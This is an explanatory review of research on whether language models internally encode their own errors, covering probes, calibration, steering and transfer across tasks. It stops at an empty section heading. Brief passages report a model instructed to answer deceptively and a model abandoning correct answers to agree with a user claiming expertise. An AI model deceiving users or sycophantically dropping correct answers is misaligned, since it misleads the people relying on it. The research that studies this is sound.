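# Do language models represent their own errors, and can they be trained to say so?

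## What it means for a model to represent its own error

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Some of what it writes is false, but it usually sounds as confident as when it is right. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for an *error signal* in the numbers that models compute as they read and write. An error signal is information from which an observer can tell that an answer is wrong or is about to be. Researchers have found such signals in many models and tasks, but they disagree about how much of the signal concerns the model's own error, whether the model uses it, and how far models can be trained to express it in their replies.

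In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 the words "Pluto is the smallest", and the model continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". This is false, because Pluto is one of the two largest known dwarf planets. Azaria and Mitchell consider it very hard to finish the sentence correctly after "smallest", but true endings exist, such as "of the nine planets that astronomers recognised in 2000".

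### From the opening words to the next one

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "smallest" come to include information about "Pluto". A small neural network then reworks each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimensions, but the two open models in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, each have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in every layer. If each word of the Pluto sentence were one token, such a model would compute 320 hidden states for it, or about 1.3 million numbers.

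*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the model's prediction depends only on the last token's state at the last layer, so everything the model uses to pick the next word has to end up in that state. From it the model computes an output score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only possible continuations of "Pluto is the smallest" were "dwarf", "celestial" and "of", with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model then takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

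For a yes-or-no question, only the model's scores for YES and NO matter. The *logit margin* is the YES score minus the NO score. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a model restricted to these two words answers YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below, whatever else its hidden states contain.

So a false sentence need not come from missing information. Azaria and Mitchell list three other routes to it. The model commits itself to each word as it goes, which is what happened with Pluto. A truth with many possible wordings may also lose to a falsehood with only one, since the wordings share out the probability among them. And random drawing sometimes lands on an unlikely word. The probability of a sentence is a poor guide to its truth for a further reason: it depends on length and on how common the words are.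 OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 in 10 million, and "The world is round and rotates" about 3 in 100 billion. (Researchers usually work with the logarithm of such figures, the *log-probability*.)

Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's hidden states should register that a sentence is false, because the model has to predict what follows. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to turn to the other planets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. A refusal is the model's own decision, so the model must encode it internally, but correctness is a relation between the output and the world. A model can write without representing that relation, so whether a given model represents it on a given task has to be measured.

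### Training a probe

The standard instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier, separate from the language model, that learns to read one property from hidden states. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, built theirs in a way that is now common. They put a question to the model, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer freely, and compared the answer with the reference, Hartford. A right answer got the label 1 and a wrong one 0. From each answer they kept a single hidden state, at one layer and one token position, and fitted a logistic regression:

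p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and the language model does not change. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures only how far along that direction a state lies. A fifth of the labelled answers were held out of training and used to choose the layer. The reported result came from a separate test set, which had 10,000 questions where the data allowed. The signal also depends on the token position and is clearest at the answer's own words, such as "Hartford".

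The held-out test is essential because a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit meaningless labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network instead of a linear probe, then randomly shuffled the true and false labels and trained it again. It still fitted 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. This is one reason most researchers prefer linear probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that non-linear probes tend to score well even on random labels, which suggests memorisation, while linear probes mostly do not. It also cites researchers who argue that only the most powerful probe gives a fair estimate of the information present, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that the signal is missing.

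### Ranking and calibration

Most results in this field are AUROC values (also written AUC). The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Take five invented answers, with wrong ones as the positive cases:

| Answer | In fact | Probe's score for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | wrong | 0.4 |
| C | right | 0.6 |
| D | right | 0.3 |
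| E | right | 0.1 |

In this example, answers A and B are wrong and C, D and E are right, which makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The probe should rank the wrong answer higher in each pair. It ranks A above C, D and E, and B above D and E but below C. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. A tie counts as half a correct pair.

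AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83, even though a rule that flags every score above 0.5 would then flag nothing. Azaria and Mitchell met this problem when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. At layer 28 the AUROC was 0.76, but the classifier leaned towards "true" and labelled only 64% of the sentences correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off near 0.88, chosen using 30% of the sentences, it labelled 71% of the rest correctly.

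A model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, a gap of 30 points. It gives another five with 60% confidence and gets two right, a gap of 20. The average gap is 25 points, so the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is 0.25. Real confidences are more scattered, so Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sort them into ten bins of equal size before averaging. A model with good calibration can still fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. If the model had given all ten answers with 50% confidence, its ECE would be zero, since five of the ten are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Scoring rules such as the Brier score reflect both calibration and ranking.

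### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then showed each model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was badly calibrated. With examples, it separated right answers from wrong ones, and on short-answer tasks it did even better when the model also saw five of its own attempts. They then trained the models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they named P(IK), for "I know". The training labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. A 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia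 questions but 0.606 on a story-completion test. The story-completion score rose to 0.853 when the training also included that kind of task. This training altered the whole model, so the result concerns what a model can learn to report, and Kadavath and colleagues conceded that the model might partly be learning which questions are hard for anyone.

Later that year, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched models' hidden states for a direction that separates true answers from false ones, without using labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. From each version's hidden state they subtracted the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the direction would not simply track the words "yes" and "no". They then searched for the direction that minimized the sum [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²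 + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it assigns to the "yes" and "no" versions being true. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. The directions they found answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, the method still scored 83.8%. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels, training a classifier on 6,084 true and false statements across six topics and testing it each time on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7b, while asking OPT-6.7b directly, with examples in the prompt, did little better than chance.

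### Decoding, use and statement

"The model knows it is wrong" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode the error | A held-out score better than the question, the answer's text and the model's output confidence allow |
| The model's behaviour depends on the signal | A change in behaviour when researchers alter the signal, and little or none when they alter something random |
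| The model says so | Text that takes back or doubts wrong answers more often than right ones |

Decoding looks easiest to show but has misled people the most. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the 2023 classifiers had been trained on statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had learned something that correlated with truth in that dataset. Properties such as "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners" could also correlate with truth and are harder to rule out.

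Question difficulty is the most common confound when probing whether a model represents errors in its own answers. A probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, without any information about the particular answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's program will pass its tests, though the hidden states still carried a signal after a correction for length. In the small models of *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the hidden state improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline from the prompt, a gain smaller than the variation between test splits. The model's visible confidence accounts for much of the rest of the probe signal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability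 of Transformers*, found that controlling for this confidence removed 60.3% of the raw probe signal on average across 14 models.

Villuri and colleagues therefore compare a probe with everything available without internal access, including the answer's text, the difficulty of the task and the logit margin. Another remedy is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison partway through the models' reasoning. Across questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

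None of this shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. As Belinkov stresses, the probe is trained separately from the model, which may never use the direction the probe identifies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test. One such intervention is *steering*, in which researchers add a vector to the model's hidden states and observe how its behavior changes. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) computed a vector v by subtracting the average hidden state after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones. They then added αv to the hidden state at an answer's last token, or subtracted it, where α sets the strength. Subtracting it, which pushes the state towards "incorrect", made models retract over 70% of their answers, while adding it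 made them retract almost none. The 70% includes correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so the experiment shows that the direction controls retraction without improving the model's judgment of its answers.

In *patching*, researchers copy all or part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a related but narrower method. It pairs questions that differ only in which of two things causes the other, then either swaps the hidden states' coordinates along one direction or deletes that coordinate.

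An accurate probe can fail such tests. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its hidden states into 16,384 features. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Over five repeats, the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction from which a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small steering doses along it produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per dose. The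 model had given no truthful answers before steering either, so the test could have detected only an increase.

A model's statements about its own errors are the easiest evidence to observe because they are in the text. They still need to be compared with the right answers, because a model that apologised after every reply would admit all its errors without helping the user tell which replies were wrong. An admission also doesn't show that the model detected an error. The model may have learned to write "I may be wrong" after certain kinds of question, with no signal about whether that particular answer is wrong.

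### Stored facts, momentary belief and the stated answer

The word "knows" is ambiguous in a second way, because it can refer to the facts a model has stored or to its judgement at a particular moment. Yang and Jia asked models to name a politician born in New York City and got answers such as Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. When asked in a separate conversation where Clinton was born, the model contradicts its earlier answer. Such separate questions bring out the model's *parametric knowledge*, the facts stored in its weights. Its *momentary belief* is what a probe reads as its judgement of the answer while it is writing, and the *stated answer* is the text itself. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted elsewhere, and found that the momentary belief still often agreed with the wrong answer. In the Pluto case, a model might list several smaller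 dwarf planets when asked, yet show no sign of doubt while writing its sentence about Pluto.

Researchers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word. Murray Shanahan objects that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains, and a text predictor might too, because doing so helps prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein would call a representation belief-like to the degree that it is accurate where the model can be expected to have the facts, coherent across negations and rewordings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. A probe that works on trivia but fails on arithmetic detects something narrower, though it may still flag wrong trivia answers well.

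## Error signals before the answer is written

The earliest point to look for an error signal is the end of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. A probe at that point cannot use clues from the answer's wording, but it can use clues from the question. Researchers disagree about how much of its success comes from recognising questions that any model would find hard.

### A direction learned from trivia

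Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions with free-form answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had retrained whole models to predict their own success, but here the models stayed as they were. The probe was simpler than a logistic regression. It used the average hidden state before right answers, μ_right, and the average before wrong ones, μ_wrong. The difference between them is the *correctness direction*:

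w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). If a new question produces the hidden state (4.5, 1), that state differs from the midpoint by (2, 0), so its score is (2 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 1.2. The score is positive, so the state lies on the side of the right answers.

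The researchers used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia, to choose a layer for each model. The AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then computed the direction from other TriviaQA questions and tested it on held-out trivia and five other question sets.

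They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was a classifier that saw only the question's text, which a separate OpenAI model had converted into 3,072 numbers. The other was the model's verbal confidence, the percentage it gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The direction and the text classifier were trained only on trivia. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the six models.

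| Questions | Trivia direction | Question text alone | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

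On trivia, the text classifier beat the hidden states in five of the six models, so success within one dataset is weak evidence of what a model represents. The direction still worked on cities and birth years, where the text classifier lost much of its accuracy, and this is better evidence. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540.

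The ranking carries over to new subjects better than the cut-off between "right" and "wrong", which shifts from one subject to another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction ranked simple sums well (AUROC 0.84), but with a cut-off chosen on trivia it classified only 52% of them correctly. A direction and cut-off fitted to sums classified 94% correctly.

The trivia direction did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K separately raised the AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68, and using more trivia questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that models may represent success at recalling facts differently from success at mathematical reasoning. But the same direction worked on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the division is not simply between facts and numbers.

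### Reading a sum before its first digit

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for the signal slightly later, at the equals sign of an addition. By then the model has processed both numbers but has not written the first digit of the result. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google that gets about 99% of three-digit additions right. It made 3,329 mistakes in 319,972 sums with results below 1,000, and all but one of those mistakes had a wrong hundreds digit. They therefore trained their probes on that digit, using 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers.

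In the later layers, the hidden states for different hundreds digits lie roughly around a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. The *circular probe* makes use of this. It has two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, which turn a hidden state h into a point on a plane, and it reads the digit from the point's angle:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

digit = 10 × θ / 360°

The function atan2 gives the angle of the point (w₂·h, w₁·h), and each digit takes up 36° of the circle. Sun and colleagues trained one such probe to read the digit the model was about to write, and another to read the digit of the true answer. If the two probes give different digits, the method predicts an error.

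Suppose the model is about to write 737 as the answer to 652 + 185, which is 837. The true-answer probe might map the hidden state to the point (0.31, −0.95), whose angle of 288° gives the digit 8. The output probe has different weights and might map the same state to (−0.31, −0.95), whose angle of 252° gives 7. Because the digits differ, the method flags the sum before the model has written anything.

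Both probes read their digit with more than 90% accuracy in the last layers. The true-answer probe cannot have been copying the model's output, which was wrong in about half of the sums, but it might have learned to add the two numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained other probes to read the individual digits of the two numbers, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy at layer 5. If the true-answer probe were doing the addition, it should have worked at that layer too, but it succeeded only much later. They suggest that the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result, which the model does not fully turn into output. This is a weaker claim than saying the model worked out the right answer and then wrote a different one.

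Most versions of the error detector were more than 90% accurate on bare sums, and the best reached about 95%. The researchers then tested detectors on addition problems adapted from GSM8K, in which the model wrote out each step as an equation. In one problem, the model added 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour and got 2,745 instead of 2,645. On 685 such equation steps, detectors reached 80% to 90% accuracy in the later layers. Detectors trained only on bare sums did almost as well, at around 85%. When the model wrote its steps in ordinary prose, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

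These results are compatible with the trivia direction's failure on GSM8K. At the end of a word problem, the model still has to choose and carry out several steps, while at an equals sign only one addition remains. The probes were also trained on the same task they were tested on, unlike the trivia direction.

The accuracy figures come from test sets in which about half of the answers were wrong, whereas Gemma would make only about 104 mistakes in 10,000 ordinary sums. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums would catch about 99 of those mistakes, but it would also flag about 495 correct sums, so only one warning in six would be justified.

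The model also fixed few of the errors that were detected. In the word problems, one detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Sun and colleagues then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. The model corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Stronger wording, such as telling the model that the step was definitely wrong, worked slightly less well.

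### Familiar names and the default refusal

Some of the models in the trivia experiments replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions lay at the "wrong" extreme of the correctness direction, further out than questions that the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, which partly explains why these questions lay towards the "wrong" end, but not why they lay beyond the other wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the direction measures confidence, and individual cases fit this reading. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring right answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for the writer A. A. Milne, whose birth it placed in 1892 instead of 1882.

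*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million *features* replaced the small neural networks inside its layers. Each feature is a component that becomes active on a particular kind of text, such as text about Texas. The researchers traced which features drove a given answer in the copy, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

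Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model does not recognise. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence and named pickleball. As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could not find a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining to answer appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the default, and the model answers "Basketball".

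The researchers then intervened:

- When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
- When they suppressed these features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.
- When they activated the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question, the model still did not refuse, contrary to what they had expected.

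The mechanism can also go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The model at first declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, but invented one when they activated the same features.

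These experiments show that the features can control whether the model answers. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism operates in some conversations, but not how many false answers it causes.

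The Karpathy case also shows why a familiarity signal is an imperfect error signal. It tracks whether the model recognises the subject of the question, and a model can recognise a person without knowing the fact the user wants. If a trivia probe detects a similar signal, it will do well when the model's wrong answers are mostly about obscure names, but it will miss confident mistakes about famous people.

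### Hard questions and the model's own errors

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates the information a probe gets about the question from the information it gets about the model, such as whether the model has stored the relevant fact. Several shortcuts let a probe predict errors from the question alone. If a model is good at science and poor at history, the probe can score well by predicting an error on every history question. It can also learn that questions with two options are easier to get right by chance, or that some topics have incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well question-side information predicts errors and subtracting that from the probe's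 score. By this measure, existing methods relied heavily on these shortcuts.

Prompt length is the easiest shortcut to measure. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, attempted 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its first program passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted whether that program would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. The experiment then removed the effect of length by fitting a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length and subtracting the prediction. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842.

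However, length is only a crude measure of difficulty. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and correcting for length does not remove any other signs of a task's tier. The model also had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have been detecting tasks that need long programs. The experiment was meant to test whether hidden states distinguish successful repairs from failed ones as well, but the model repaired only 20 of its 266 failed programs in up to four further attempts, too few to tell.

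Results on the same benchmark suggest that a task's wording predicts success much better than its length does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden-state probes with a classifier given only weighted counts of the words in the prompt. Both predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 and the word-count classifier's was 0.84. For a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the word-count classifier did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Correcting for length alone would leave most of the wording's predictive power unaccounted for.

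Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained two probes on the same hidden states, taken before the model answered. One was trained to predict how hard a problem is for people, and the other how often the model itself would succeed. The roughly 4,000 problems came from American school mathematics competitions, and the researchers used students' results to measure human difficulty. They scored each probe by rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted order is exactly right and 0 means that it is unrelated to the true order. Across five model settings, the probes predicted human difficulty (0.83 to 0.87) better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

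In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for the model's own success still predicted failures better than the human difficulty ratings did, whether the model reasoned briefly or at length. However, the probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more. On several sets of mathematics problems, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Much of what determines the answer also happens after the probe's measurement. This matters more for current models, which often reason for thousands of tokens.

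A stricter test is whether a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and another on Gemma's. If the probes detect only how difficult a question is, both should predict about equally well. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's states did about as well as probes trained on the model's own states for mathematics questions, and for factual questions with two of the three models.

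This result has two possible explanations, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Gemma's hidden states might indicate only how hard a question is, or they might indicate whether Gemma itself will succeed, which usually matches whether Llama will. To distinguish between these explanations, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

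On those questions, a model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was small. In a comparison that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models, averaged over layers. The choice of questions probably exaggerates the advantage, because when two models disagree, anything Gemma's states reveal about Gemma's success makes them worse at predicting the other model's. But that can happen only if the states carry information about a particular model, so the gap is still evidence that they encode more than a question's difficulty.

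In mathematics there was no such advantage, and on one set of word problems the other models' states usually did better. If some problems are hard for language models in general but not for students, this fits the finding that GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states predict its failures better than students' results do. The mathematics result does not show that models lack information about their own calculations, because Ashuach and colleagues read the hidden states at the end of the question, while Sun and colleagues read them at the equals sign.

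For facts, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues think this advantage reflects each model's retrieval of its own stored facts. They also found that the names and nouns in a question, without its grammar, account for a substantial part of the probes' success on factual questions. Both findings are consistent with a familiarity signal like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although nobody has yet shown that the probes and the "known entity" features detect the same thing.

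## Error signals in the words of the answer

A model's hidden state at the end of a question is the same whatever answer it goes on to write. If random sampling produces "Hartford" on one attempt and "New Haven" on the next, a probe reading that state gives both answers the same score. The probe can estimate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, but not whether a particular answer is correct. That requires hidden states from the answer itself, and a response of several sentences contains dozens of them.

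### Where the signal peaks

Orgad and colleagues compared these positions in four open models: Mistral-7b, Llama3-8b, and the instruction-tuned version of each. Their ten sets of questions covered trivia, film roles, arithmetic problems, the sentiment of film reviews, and puzzles such as whether "it" in a sentence refers to a trophy or a suitcase. Many earlier researchers had forced models to answer in a word or two, but Orgad and colleagues let them write at any length. They generated each answer by always taking the most likely next token (*greedy decoding*), and they left out refusals.

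They found that the choice of token matters greatly. The *exact answer tokens* are the tokens that, if replaced, would change whether the answer is right, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" qualifies, because changing "iconic" to "historic" leaves the answer right.

The signal followed a similar pattern in nearly all the models and datasets. It was strong right after the question, weakened as the response began, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again towards the end, but not as high as that peak. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. It was 0.71 at the final token of the response, where many earlier researchers had placed their probes.

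Orgad and colleagues compared the probe with two measures of confidence that need no training. The first is the lowest score that the model's output layer gave to any token of the exact answer, since one doubtful token makes the whole answer doubtful. The second is P(True), the self-evaluation that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The table gives the best AUROC on TriviaQA across the versions of each measure.

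| Model | Probe at the exact answer | Output confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The probe's lead of about ten points comes from Mistral-7b-instruct. In the two models without instruction tuning, the output probabilities ranked trivia answers as well as the probe did. The probe scored about the same in all four models, but output confidence was less informative in the tuned ones. So on trivia, some of the information the probe seems to uncover may have been available in a model's output probabilities before tuning. Other tasks give stronger evidence for a separate internal signal. In the untuned Mistral-7b, the probe beat output confidence by 0.96 to 0.84 on arithmetic problems and by 0.89 to 0.58 on Winobias, a set of sentences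 in which the model must decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to.

The way answers were located could have inflated the probe's scores. If a response to a factual question contained the reference answer, software found it by matching the text. If not, a language model picked out the exact answer. Right and wrong answers therefore went through different procedures, and the probe might have detected that difference in the token it read. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, avoided this problem by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to locate the answer in every response. Their probes still reached 0.78 on TriviaQA for Llama-3-8B and 0.82 for a later version of Mistral-7B, a little below the earlier figures but well above chance.

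### From one task to another

If a model represented the correctness of its answers in the same way everywhere, a probe trained on trivia should also work on film reviews or arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested each probe on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, which appears to support a universal signal.

The support is weak, however. The researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.40 became 0.60 and no score could fall below 0.5. The probes also rarely outperformed output confidence, which requires no training. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe trained on another task would need an AUROC above 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on arithmetic to do better than output confidence.

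The exceptions were tasks that call on similar skills. Probes carried over among three datasets that require recalled facts, and among three that require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness. This is consistent with the finding by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that their trivia direction worked on birth years and cities but not on school word problems. One of Orgad and colleagues' results fits this explanation less well. Trivia probes transferred to arithmetic better than arithmetic probes transferred to trivia, and they could not explain why.

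A probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that a general signal is missing. Training only on trivia doesn't favour a direction that works everywhere over one that works only on trivia. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model had abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, including the cases where the model had given in to the user.

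So a general direction can exist even when probes trained on single tasks miss it. However, most of the statements came from another model, Gemini-3-Pro, and when Llama agreed with the user, it had given a different answer without that pressure. Both tests therefore concern falsehoods that Llama might be able to recognise, and they don't show that its honest mistakes in trivia and arithmetic share a signal. Ying and colleagues found that steering along the narrower directions raised the model's confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. The model may therefore encode a general signal of truth without using it to choose its answers.

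### Scattered errors and repeated errors

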